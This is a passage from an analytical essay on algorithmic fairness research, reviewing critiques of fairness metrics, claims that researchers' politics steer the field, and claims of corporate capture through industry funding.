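*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) draws a similar distinction from the law of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision, while substantive equality concerns whether a decision adds to an existing social hierarchy. Green imagines a tool that perfectly predicts which defendants will reoffend. Because it makes no errors, it would have equal error rates for every race and satisfy predictive parity. It would still send a larger share of Black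 defendants to jail because they reoffend at a higher rate, which Green attributes to segregation, underfunded schools and other past and present discrimination.

Green therefore proposes that reformers first establish whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision reinforces that hierarchy. Next they look for reforms that would change the conditions behind the disparity, such as better access to education and housing, or reduce the harm the decision can do, for instance by jailing far fewer people before trial. The last step is to ask whether an algorithm could help. Several American states, for example, use algorithms to speed up the clearing of old criminal records. If the disparity doesn't reflect a hierarchy and the decision doesn't reinforce one, Green accepts the ordinary formal methods.

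Defenders of those methods say that mathematics forces people to state trade-offs they would otherwise leave vague. Green replies that it clarifies only the trade-offs inside the decision under study and treats everything else as fixed. This criticism is fair, but the word "escape" in Green's title is too strong. As long as a court detains anyone on the basis of risk, it needs a cutoff, and if groups have different base rates, there will still be a conflict over which errors to equalize. Jailing fewer people reduces the damage but doesn't remove that conflict. Deciding which hierarchies matter is also a political judgement, although Green makes it openly.

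### From neutrality to "reasonable partiality"

The sociologist Benbouzid (2022), in *L'équité dans la machine*, contrasts this field with the history of statistics. Since the nineteenth century, statisticians have tried to keep politics out of their instruments. To them, a bias was an error that moved a measurement away from the truth. In fairness research, an accurate record may itself be the problem. The retail chain's files may correctly report whom its managers promoted, even if those promotions were unfair. Anyone who "corrects" a model trained on those files moves it away from the record and towards outcomes they consider better.

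Benbouzid concludes that fairness researchers have replaced neutrality with "reasonable partiality", meaning that they state and defend their expert judgements instead of relying on a procedure that removes judgement. Benbouzid finds the same tendency in the sequence of their methods, each of which requires more interpretation than the last. Comparing group averages requires relatively little interpretation. Comparing individuals requires a decision about who is similar to whom. A causal analysis requires a theory of how discrimination works, because the analyst has to specify, for example, that sex affects experience and experience affects promotion.

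The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since researchers on employment tests were already asking one another in the 1970s to make their values explicit. "Reasonable" also needs a standard. No later observation will show that a researcher was partial to the right degree, whereas a biopsy can show whether a radiologist's judgement was right.

### Narayanan's case against the fairness frame

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote the field's textbook with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt and then moved on to other subjects. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay published in 2026 in a collection of debates on AI ethics, Narayanan (2025) calls writing the textbook a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He may judge the field harshly because he left it, but he knows the mathematics as well as anyone who still defends it.

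Selbst and colleagues had already called treating fairness as a property of software a category error in 2019, meaning the mistake of giving a thing a property that only a different kind of thing can have. Narayanan thinks fairness belongs to the whole arrangement that produces a decision, including the organization, its staff and the people it decides about. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants across the state benefited more than Black defendants, even though the two groups saw similar increases in release within any one county. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities, which nobody could have found by examining the scores.

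Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had shown no racial disparity. Courts would still use it to lock people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. People disagree about whether this is justified, and equal error rates would not settle that disagreement.

The essay's main political argument is that fairness is popular among different professions partly because it offers what Narayanan calls "a back door for values". In the United States, debates about redistribution are partisan and rarely produce results. Technical language takes these questions out of public view and makes them look like work for experts, while lawyers can present the same changes as enforcing existing discrimination law. Yet fairness researchers insist that a rule can look neutral and still put a group at a disadvantage, and Narayanan points out that the same is true of corrections.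 No neutral calculation can determine how strong a correction should be, so the apparent escape from politics is "a mirage". Barocas had warned in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise, and that people would resist them once they noticed.

Amazon's free same-day delivery is Narayanan's main example. In 2016 the company used data to choose which neighbourhoods to serve, and said that it considered only efficiency and cost. Journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities in where people live and what they earn. It is less clear how large a disparity would be acceptable, and how much historical inequality a delivery company has to correct. Researchers could write a fairness definition to match almost any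 answer. Narayanan wants the public to settle such questions through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. Narayanan also wants scholars to try to persuade the public, and says the field has avoided doing so, partly because some members think it takes too long.

The essay doesn't fully address a weakness of democratic politics, which is that a majority may be content with a disparity that harms a minority. Civil rights law exists partly to stop majorities from deciding every such question as they like. Narayanan could reply that legislatures passed those laws after a long public struggle. That history supports the case for persuasion, but it also means that an engineer who applies an existing law isn't necessarily introducing a hidden political choice.

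Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. Its successes include changes to Facebook's advertising system and a British police risk tool, and Amazon's decision to scrap a program that screened résumés. These fixes took public scrutiny and sometimes legal pressure. Elsewhere the problems were deeper, or people had no way to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over a system that accused people of welfare fraud brought down the government. A collection of cases cannot establish how often fairness work succeeds. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

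The essay proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organizations that make decisions partly by software. Narayanan starts from Charles Lindblom's 1959 account of policymaking, in which officials compare a few possible policies and find out what they value by choosing between them, rather than ranking their values first and then looking for the best means. Caseworkers then apply the policy with some discretion. Software disrupts this process because somebody has to write down the goal in advance. If nobody with the proper authority does so, the programmers will, and they may choose whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan thinks this has already happened in medicine, where algorithms for allocating donated organs have prioritized the total benefit from transplants over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

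Researchers would therefore look for ways to set goals in public and revise them as the consequences become clear. They would also measure things that fairness studies usually omit, such as the cost of appeals, or whether an agency would do more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most.

The New York bail simulations showed that an algorithm could rank defendants better than judges could, but society still had to choose the cutoff. One of Narayanan's examples addresses that choice. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Most people dreaded jail so much that a defendant would have to be extremely dangerous for detention to prevent more harm than it caused. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such defendants. Other researchers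 could dispute the survey's method, but it shows that measurement can inform a political choice without replacing it. Narayanan wants fairness researchers to measure more than most of them do now, and to measure different things.

### Medicine and engineering also begin with chosen goals

If value judgements at the start made all later results subjective, very little science would be objective. Doctors who test a cancer drug must decide whether to measure survival, tumour size or quality of life. Engineers who design a dam must decide how rare a flood it should withstand. Once they have decided, people with different values can check whether the patients lived longer or the dam will hold.

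Whether 35 of the 100 women at the retail chain who met their sales targets won promotion is likewise a matter of fact. Jacobs and Wallach therefore go too far when they say that measurement is "never objective" because it involves assumptions. By that standard, a person's height would not be objective either, since someone has to decide whether to measure it with shoes on.

The critics can answer that in medicine the people concerned usually share a goal, because most patients want to live longer, whereas employers, successful applicants and rejected applicants want different things. The dispute over donated organs shows that this is a difference of degree. Developers can also build medical software to predict the wrong thing. Tal (2023), in *Target Specification Bias*, argues that to judge a medical model's accuracy, developers should check whether the labels in the data represent what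 the doctor needs to know, as well as whether the model's predictions match those labels.

A better answer is that calling a program "fair" doesn't tell readers what the researchers valued, and readers may take it as a verdict on the whole hiring process. A medical result such as "Patients who took the drug lived four months longer" shows exactly what the doctors valued. Fairness researchers can easily be as clear by naming the groups, the outcome and the rate they compared.

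Careful wording won't help if a measure changes the goal after people start to use it. Selbst and colleagues note that judges have at least seven recognized reasons for punishing someone, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score bears mainly on one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight, although no legislature decided that they should. Green and Hu (2018) describe the same danger in *The Myth in the Methodology*. If this happens, value judgements enter while the score is in use as well as at the start, and an analyst who tests only the score's accuracy will miss the change. Researchers could study whether judges' priorities shift in this way by comparing the reasons judges give before and after a court adopts a tool.

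Some choices are still better than others. Green and Hu say so explicitly, and add that the conflicts between fairness criteria show only that "there are no easy answers". For example, if a retail chain tries to make its figures look better by defining good employees as those who get promoted, it has made a bad choice, and the applicants it turned down can explain what is wrong with it.

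## The view that advocacy and researchers' politics have steered the field

Narayanan and Green argue that fairness metrics involve political choices. Some computer scientists, conservative politicians and advocacy groups agree, but they also think that most fairness researchers are left-wing. In their view, these researchers keep making choices that lean left and seldom realize they are making political choices.

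Some of these critics claim only that politics determines which questions researchers ask, while others believe that it also affects the answers.

### How a field could become biased without cheating

Critics trace the field's direction to shared convictions. If nearly everyone at a conference believes that racial gaps usually come from discrimination, a project will seem successful only if it finds a gap. Colleagues who doubt this view, they say, keep quiet because they could lose friends or a job by speaking up. Researchers get attention for papers that uncover bias. Over time, people who would have asked other questions leave the field or never join it.

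Selective publication can distort the record even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose 200 teams each audit a different hiring program, and none of the programs treats Black and white applicants differently. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about ten teams will find a gap by chance, about five in each direction. If only the five that find Black applicants worse off publish their results, readers will see five honest papers, all reporting bias. Readers can't detect the problem by checking the arithmetic in those papers, because they would need to know about the unpublished audits.

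To make this case, critics have to show that fairness researchers share a political outlook, that those who dissent are penalized, and that published findings lean one way as a result. They have much better evidence for the shared outlook than for the skewed findings.

### Domingos and the NeurIPS impact statements

NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, began in 2020 to require most papers to state their "broader impacts" on society. The organizers also set up an ethics review and announced that they might reject a paper for creating or reinforcing unfair bias, whatever its scientific quality. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter that December and then in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm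 now needed a section on its social goods and evils. A month later, in Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), he called the new rules "ideological litmus tests".

The first rule's required statement did not itself make anyone profess a political view, since an author could write that a faster algorithm would do good or would have no particular social effect. Domingos had a better case against the rejection rule, because people disagree deeply about which differences between groups are unfair, and the rule let reviewers enforce their own answer. But neither essay gives the evidence a reader would want, an example of a paper that NeurIPS rejected for its politics. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes data scientists as divided along ideological lines over impact statements, with one side defending academic freedom and value-neutral science and the other doubting that such science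 is possible.

Domingos also argued on technical grounds that machine learning algorithms are complex formulas that contain no concept of race or sex and can no more be racist than the formula y = ax + b, so "debiasing" them means adding bias. The formula is unbiased before training, but training sets the values of a and b from the data. If y is a manager's rating, x is the number of career breaks an employee has taken, and managers have marked mothers down for taking breaks, then a will be negative and the program will give a lower rating to the next mother who has taken breaks. Domingos accepted that data can be biased, so the disagreement is about whether anyone should correct the result and who decides by how much.

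The op-ed gives two examples of correction: a credit-card company that rejects better applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women, and a parole tool that recommends releasing more dangerous prisoners to release Black and white prisoners in proportion. Both are close to demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues had rejected as a sufficient definition of fairness nine years earlier. Domingos was right that corrections often reduce performance, as the credit-score calculations by Hardt and colleagues show. But he assumed that the program was already predicting the right thing. The health programmes that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs were predicting the wrong thing, and correcting that mistake would help them do their job.

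Domingos cited the reaction to his tweets as evidence that dissent is penalized. Other researchers insulted him, and someone threatened him with a sex-discrimination complaint. A professor at the California Institute of Technology, who also directed research at a large company, published a list of people, many of them junior researchers, who had followed Domingos or liked his posts. Domingos's department publicly distanced itself from his views.

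By his own account, Domingos suffered no formal professional consequences. He reported that the professor apologized and left Twitter, dozens of computer scientists signed a letter against repressive tactics, and colleagues began to discuss the suppressed subjects freely again. He also reported that investors and customers had put pressure on the professor's employer, and he advised readers in his position to use their opponents' tactics against them. Both sides were willing to threaten someone's standing at work. The episode supports the claim that dissent can harm researchers, especially junior ones whose names appear on a list. But it is one participant's account of one quarrel, and it doesn't show how many people stay silent or what they would have published.

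### LeCun, Gebru and the blurred photograph

Domingos named Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as another prominent target. LeCun's dispute began in June 2020 with PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. A blurred picture doesn't contain enough detail to recover the original, so PULSE uses a second program, trained on photographs from the website Flickr, to generate realistic faces. It searches these for one that would match the blurred picture if it were blurred too. When a user entered a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, PULSE produced the face of a white man.

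LeCun wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. The Flickr photographs showed mostly white people, and he said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing and that biased datasets alone did not explain the harms of machine learning.

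LeCun was largely right about why PULSE produced a white face. Its developers also thought the training photographs were the likely cause, though they allowed for other factors. But the design of such a program can matter even when the data stay the same. Suppose a blurred picture could equally well have come from a white face or a Black one, and 70% of the faces in the training set are white. A program that picks at random among the matching faces will return a white one about 70% of the time. If its designer instead chose a rule that always returns a face from the most common group, it will return a white one every time.

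Gebru was also asking a wider question than LeCun, about how machine learning comes to harm people. The answer depends on who builds a system, who tests it and what institutions do with it. Better training data would not have changed how Kentucky's judges used their bail scores, for example. LeCun can be right about why one program produced its output even if Gebru is right that not every harm can be reduced to data.

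People were soon arguing more about conduct than about the technical question. LeCun answered with a long series of posts, and Gebru's supporters thought he was explaining her own specialty to her. His supporters thought people were punishing a scientist for saying something true. LeCun said he was sorry about how he had communicated, asked everyone to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics, and announced that he was leaving Twitter, though he later returned.

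Critics of the field take the episode as evidence that even a very senior researcher can suffer for describing bias as a data problem. That is a reasonable reading of how people behaved, although LeCun's request shows that Gebru was under attack as well. Their behavior does not help explain why PULSE produced a white face, which anyone could investigate by changing the photographs or the search rule and running the program again.

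### Google's Gemini images

Critics who see "debiasing" as added bias found an example in February 2024. Google's chatbot Gemini had just begun to generate pictures of people, and users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era or the American founding fathers received images of Black, Asian and Native American people in those roles. Within weeks, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

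Domingos predicted in 2020 that people would insert favoured groups into algorithms and make the algorithms perform worse, and the pictures fit that prediction closely. The critics argue that Google's staff had absorbed the field's values so thoroughly that nobody stopped an obvious mistake before the launch.

Defenders of fairness research reply that this was a product decision, and that no study had concluded that a picture of the founding fathers should include people who weren't there. Researchers had found that image programs asked for a doctor or an engineer tend to show white men more often than their share of the real workforce would justify. Google tried to fix that problem but applied its remedy far too broadly. The mistake resembles the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues described in 2019.

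This is a good defence of the measurements, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism of the field. A researcher who reports that an image program shows too few women engineers has already chosen a standard for the right number, whether that is today's workforce, the general population or an ideal. If researchers leave that standard vague, a company can easily conclude that more variety is always better. The Gemini case is therefore some evidence that the field's values influence products and that engineers can apply them without thinking, but it doesn't show that any published error rate was wrong.

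### Federal grants and school lessons

Senator Ted Cruz made this charge about American science as a whole. In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides more than half of all federal money for academic computer science. They searched the descriptions of 32,198 grants for words and phrases from a list that had 699 entries, according to the science magazine Undark (2025). They flagged 3,483 grants, worth $2.05 billion, as promoting "neo-Marxist" ideas or diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning efforts to include and support groups that institutions have excluded. By the staff's count, such grants rose from 0.29% of new awards in 2021 to 27% in 2024.

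The report's main AI example is a grant of about $5 million to three universities for a project on "gendered racial equity" in AI education. One of the project's leaders, Angela Stewart, had written in 2020 that people should not ask whether AI is good or fair but "how it shifts power". The Daily Wire's *27% of National Science Foundation Grants Went To DEI Projects, Study Finds* presented Stewart's grant as part of the "millions" spent on politicizing AI. Her remark is openly political, but it rejects the question fairness researchers try to answer, and the grant was for teaching. The report's staff sorted grants into five categories, such as race and environmental justice, and did not count algorithmic fairness research separately.

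The staff's method also makes the totals unreliable. ProPublica found that the list included a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because the application contained the words "diversify" and "female". In *Weaponized metascience* (2025), Dan Hicks, a computational social scientist and a strong opponent of the report, points out that the published method includes an impossible step. The staff removed every grant that matched only one keyword, then reported removing another 5,715 of them in a second pass, when none should have been left. Hicks allows that a much larger keyword list in the second pass could explain this, in which case the staff described their work badly.

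The most common keywords were mild. Forms of "underrepresented" appeared 2,716 times and "equity" or "equitable" 2,550 times, while "racism" or "racist" appeared 100 times. *Defending Hidden Figures*, a staff report by House Science Committee Democrats, points out that a 2010 law requires every applicant to describe how a project could benefit society, and that many do so by promising to reach groups with few members in science. A chemist could end up on the list for such a promise even if it changed nothing about the chemistry. "Minority" appeared 1,362 times, but in machine learning the "minority class" is the rarer category in a dataset, such as fraudulent payments.

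The rise from 0.29% to 27% is so steep that the method may account for part of it. Applicants were already describing social benefits in 2021, so a keyword search should have flagged far more than one grant in 300. Cruz's press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research*, exaggerated the figures further by reporting that more than a quarter of all NSF "spending" went to left-wing causes. The report's figure covered only new grants in the first months of one year, and the flagged share over the whole period was about 11%. Even Minding the Campus' *Division, Extremism, and Ideology at the National Science Foundation*, which accepts the main charge, criticizes the report's partisan tone as unpersuasive.

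Cruz's staff also quoted stronger evidence. A White House task force under President Biden told agencies to build DEI into "all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". This was a direct political instruction, and it gave applicants good reason to write their proposals accordingly. It is evidence of pressure on what researchers proposed and how they described it, but it doesn't establish that the pressure changed any results. The government has since applied pressure in the opposite direction by cancelling grants.

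In a 2026 report, Defending Education, an advocacy group formerly called Parents Defending Education, objected to how several universities teach and study "algorithmic bias". Its reporter Casey Ryan told The Center Square that many universities had only "pretended to backtrack" from DEI the year before. The group fears that people who define "responsible AI" along these lines will build one ideology into tools that millions of children use.

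The Taiwanese news story *美大學AI教育工具引爭議* (葉, 2026) lists the report's examples. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology curriculum that has reached 1.5 million students includes an ethics course in which pupils train a program on biased data and see the results go wrong. The University of California, Berkeley, has a project on whether ChatGPT discriminates by treating standard American English as the default, and Columbia University has one to test how chatbots respond to LGBTQ+ people. Morgan State University paid teachers $4,000 each for a six-week summer programme on AI.

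The pupils' exercise correctly teaches that a program trained on unrepresentative examples will make predictable mistakes, which a class could also demonstrate with pictures of cats. Defending Education has a better argument about emphasis. The examples of bias are race, sex and language, though a course could also have covered bias against rural families or religious believers, and pupils may come away thinking that every gap needs correcting. Both sides of this dispute about framing are advocates. A handful of projects picked by a group that opposes them can't show what most universities teach.

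### What members of FAccT reported about their politics

The best-known data on the field's politics come from a survey of its own members. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people who had written papers for FAccT, reviewed them or helped organize the conference between 2018 and 2021. Sixty (6.5%) replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest wrote in their own answers, most often "socialist".

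With so few replies, the percentages could be misleading. Answering was voluntary, and a conservative might well hesitate to state an unpopular view in a survey run by colleagues, even an anonymous one. Suppose 10% of the 918 were conservatives or libertarians. If they had been as willing to answer as everyone else, the chance that none would appear among the replies would have been about 0.3%. If they had been only a third as willing, it would have been about 13%. The survey is therefore compatible with a modest conservative minority that was reluctant to answer, but a large one would have had to avoid the survey almost entirely.

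The survey's mailing list left out people whose papers FAccT had rejected, unless they had another role at the conference. This matters for the critics' argument because any political filtering would happen partly during paper selection, and the survey can't show whether the people it left out had different politics.

Laufer and colleagues also looked for moral values in the conference's papers. They used a theory from social psychology that traces moral judgements to five "foundations", and a dictionary of words associated with each. Earlier research had found that liberals emphasize care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The dictionary matched 48,473 words in the papers.

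| Foundation | Words that affirm it | Words for its violation | Frequent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 35.0% | 18.5% | fair, equal, bias, discrimination |
| Loyalty | 19.1% | 0.04% | group, community |
| Authority | 18.2% | 0.6% | order, protect, police |
| Care | 12.0% | 4.7% | health, protect, harm |
| Sanctity | 2.4% | 1.4% | body, organic, disease |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some words, such as "protect", count towards more than one foundation. Laufer and colleagues noticed that words like "group" and "protected", which contribute to the high shares for loyalty and authority, mostly appeared in discussions of fairness, as in "protected group". They took the counts as suggestive evidence that the papers concentrate on care and fairness.

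The counts are weak evidence about politics, because papers at a conference on fairness will contain the word "fair" whatever their authors' politics. Comparing papers on the same subject, such as credit scoring, by authors with different politics would provide better evidence.

All five researchers identified with liberal, progressive or left-wing values, which makes it hard to dismiss their figures as a conservative attack. They wrote that their backgrounds had "undoubtedly" shaped their questions and their interpretation of the data. They began the study believing that FAccT would benefit from more varied politics.

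Some respondents shared the critics' worries. One complained of colleagues who view research through "a specific ideological prism rather than a scientific prism", and another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Others wanted the field to be more radical and to focus more on power and capitalism. Shared politics narrows the range of views in the field, but people on the left evidently still disagree about whether to improve algorithms or oppose them. The field's published disputes over metrics are further evidence that shared politics doesn't produce agreement.

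### Do researchers' politics change their results?

An experiment on immigration research gives better evidence than any survey could on whether researchers' politics affect their findings. The organizers first asked 158 researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They then gave the researchers, working in 71 teams, the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

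Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. A statistically significant negative effect appeared in 11.9% of the models from anti-immigration teams and 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. Five research design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two camps. Other participants, who reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, scored both camps lower than moderate teams.

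An earlier analysis, which Breznau co-wrote, found no such effect when it compared teams after adjusting for the methods they chose. Borjas and Breznau argue that this adjustment hides the influence analysts should look for, because politics may affect results through the choice of method. Jung and colleagues raised a similar objection to conventional studies of discrimination.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged the new result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. The two camps' average estimates differ by only 0.033 before adjustment and by 0.085 after adjustment, mainly for the teams' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl traced the larger figure to the way Borjas and Breznau had grouped disciplines. Some groups contained only one team, and adjusting for such a group absorbs that team's result, so the team no longer counts for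 or against the hypothesis. Four teams dropped out this way, and their 80 estimates contradicted the claim of bias. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post about the dispute, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models and found a significant effect only in the original one and two close variants.

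Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". They stand by their conclusions and say they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample. Even so, an effect that depends so heavily on how analysts group disciplines is weak evidence for a general claim about politics and science. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for more varied opinions in universities, also points out that nobody knows the correct answer, so the experiment can't identify which teams were wrong.

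Experiments on peer review support the critics more directly. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which Norwegian researchers judged a made-up study of relations between majority and minority groups. They all saw the same design with a randomly assigned conclusion, and they rated the design more highly when the conclusion suited left-liberal views. Fairness researchers study similar subjects. If their reviewers behave the same way, papers that find discrimination will be easier to publish, much as in the example of the 200 audits.

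The immigration experiment may apply only partly to fairness research. Like the immigration teams, an auditor makes many choices, including which groups to compare, which outcome to use and how large a gap matters, and could drift towards a preferred answer without noticing. But the immigration teams were trying to isolate a cause from survey data, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Once an auditor has chosen the groups and the outcome, a false positive rate is a simple fraction that an opponent can recompute. Politics is therefore more likely to affect the choice of measure than the resulting number, and causal studies of discrimination are probably more exposed to political influence than simple audits.

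Some published results are unwelcome to people who oppose algorithmic tools on principle. In the New York bail study, for example, the algorithm did better than the judges. Such results are not completely suppressed, but there could still be a milder tendency to favour some results over others.

Domingos does not test whether politics changes the findings of fairness research, and Cruz's staff counted words in grant descriptions rather than examining results. Researchers could test this by copying the immigration experiment. They would ask several dozen teams about their politics, then give them all the same lending records and have each team report whether the lender disadvantaged any group. The organizers could plant a gap of known size in some of the files so they would know which teams were right, unlike in the immigration study. They would have to recruit well beyond FAccT to find enough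 conservatives to compare.

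## The view that company money keeps the field away from politics

Unlike Domingos and Cruz, who think fairness research is too political, critics who allege corporate capture think it is not political enough, and they blame the companies that fund much of it. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology firms of "ethics washing", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He said the firms funded academic research on ethics to look active while they stalled real regulation.

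### Why a technical fix suits a company

A hypothetical company makes $50 million a year by selling face recognition to police, and its program misidentifies Black people more often than white people. The company can spend a few million dollars on better training photographs, but a law that stopped police from using the program would cost it $50 million a year. If it gives universities $1 million a year to study more accurate face recognition, the grants pay for themselves as long as they lower the yearly chance of a ban by more than two percentage points. The professors can measure error rates accurately and still help persuade legislators that error rates are the problem.

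Rodrigo Ochigame made this argument in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), after 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame distinguishes three ways to govern a technology: voluntary principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies can accept the first two, and large companies may even prefer moderate laws to none, because they can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller rivals can. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned their own use of face recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a moderate law that required tests for bias.

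Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 it drafted a statement on a California bill that would have replaced cash bail with a system relying more on risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such scores and objected that the draft treated the scores as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts thought no court should detain anyone on a score alone, without a hearing. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately to a financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say".

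This is good evidence that an industry group softened its academic members' advice, but weaker evidence of why it did so. Ochigame acknowledges that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold risk scores for bail. Some members may have believed that a better score would help defendants, as the New York bail simulations suggest it could.

Ochigame also asked Cynthia Dwork how she came to study fairness. Dwork said that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her. She added that managers at Microsoft, then her employer, encouraged the work because the company was building an advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes Dwork's intentions were honest. Microsoft's reasons for supporting her don't affect whether her mathematics is correct, but they help explain why a large company was willing to pay for it.

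The Intercept goes further and asserts that most well-funded work on ethical AI follows the industry's agenda. It gives no count of studies to support this.

### Who has taken company money

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to count the ties between computer science professors and 14 large technology companies. They searched the websites and published CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. In the table, a "direct grant" means research money or an award from one of the companies. "Any tie" also includes a company fellowship during graduate study and any past job, internship or consulting work.

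| Professors | Number | Direct grant, where known | Direct grant, of all | Any tie, where known | Any tie, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Work on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| Work on ethics of AI | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure leaves out the 16 ethics researchers whose websites gave too little information. A single mention of an internship is enough to show that a professor had a company tie, but ruling one out takes a fairly complete CV, so the known cases probably overstate the share with ties. The share would be 65% if none of the 16 had a tie and 98% if all of them did. Either way, a majority had one, although the count treats a summer internship twenty years ago the same as a current grant.

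The ethics researchers were also no more likely to hold company grants than AI researchers in general. Companies evidently funded AI research of every kind, and the table doesn't show that they singled out ethics. The four universities are among the richest and best known in North America, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the figures to academics elsewhere.

They compare this funding with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a committee to pay independent scientists, and by 1986 its successor had given more than $130 million in grants and funded nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, and they funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.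 The industry influenced the field by choosing which scientists to pay, so it could do this even if the scientists were all honest.

Historians know this because lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release their files. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such files for technology companies, and say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence academics. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They also say they chose it partly for the gut reaction it provokes. They disclose that one of them had been an intern at Google.

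### An audit that the audited company paid for

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) closely examines one paper, an audit of a hiring program sold by Pymetrics. The program scored job applicants by how closely their test results resembled those of an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics gave a team at Northeastern University access to its source code, paid the team, and set the criteria for the audit. The team found that the program satisfied the four-fifths rule, and FAccT published the result in 2021. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The lead author, Christo Wilson, sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

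The Northeastern team disclosed the payment and the limits on its work in the published paper, and wrote that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues do not show that any of the ratios were wrong, but they object that the audit accepted the company's definition of fairness and left out much that matters to applicants, such as whether they can appeal. They also doubt that the paper would have appeared if the program had failed. Readers cannot check that doubt from the published paper alone, as with the 200 audits in the earlier example.

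The auditors' best defence is that they could not have read the source code without the company's consent. Outsiders can test a product that anyone can buy, but the company can dispute the results. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported in 2019 that Amazon's face analysis made more mistakes on women and on darker-skinned people than its competitors' did, Amazon replied that the pair had not tested its latest version. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and they want laws to open those systems to researchers with no ties to the companies.

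Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that researchers depend on companies for more than grants or permissions. Whittaker attributes the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade mainly to data and computing power that a handful of companies control, so even researchers who criticize those companies depend on them. This argument is more convincing for some fairness research than for others. Researchers studying how a large commercial model behaves need its owner's cooperation to see the training data, but Hardt and colleagues needed only tables of credit scores, and Jung and colleagues used police records. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the theory of capture to human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

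### Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google

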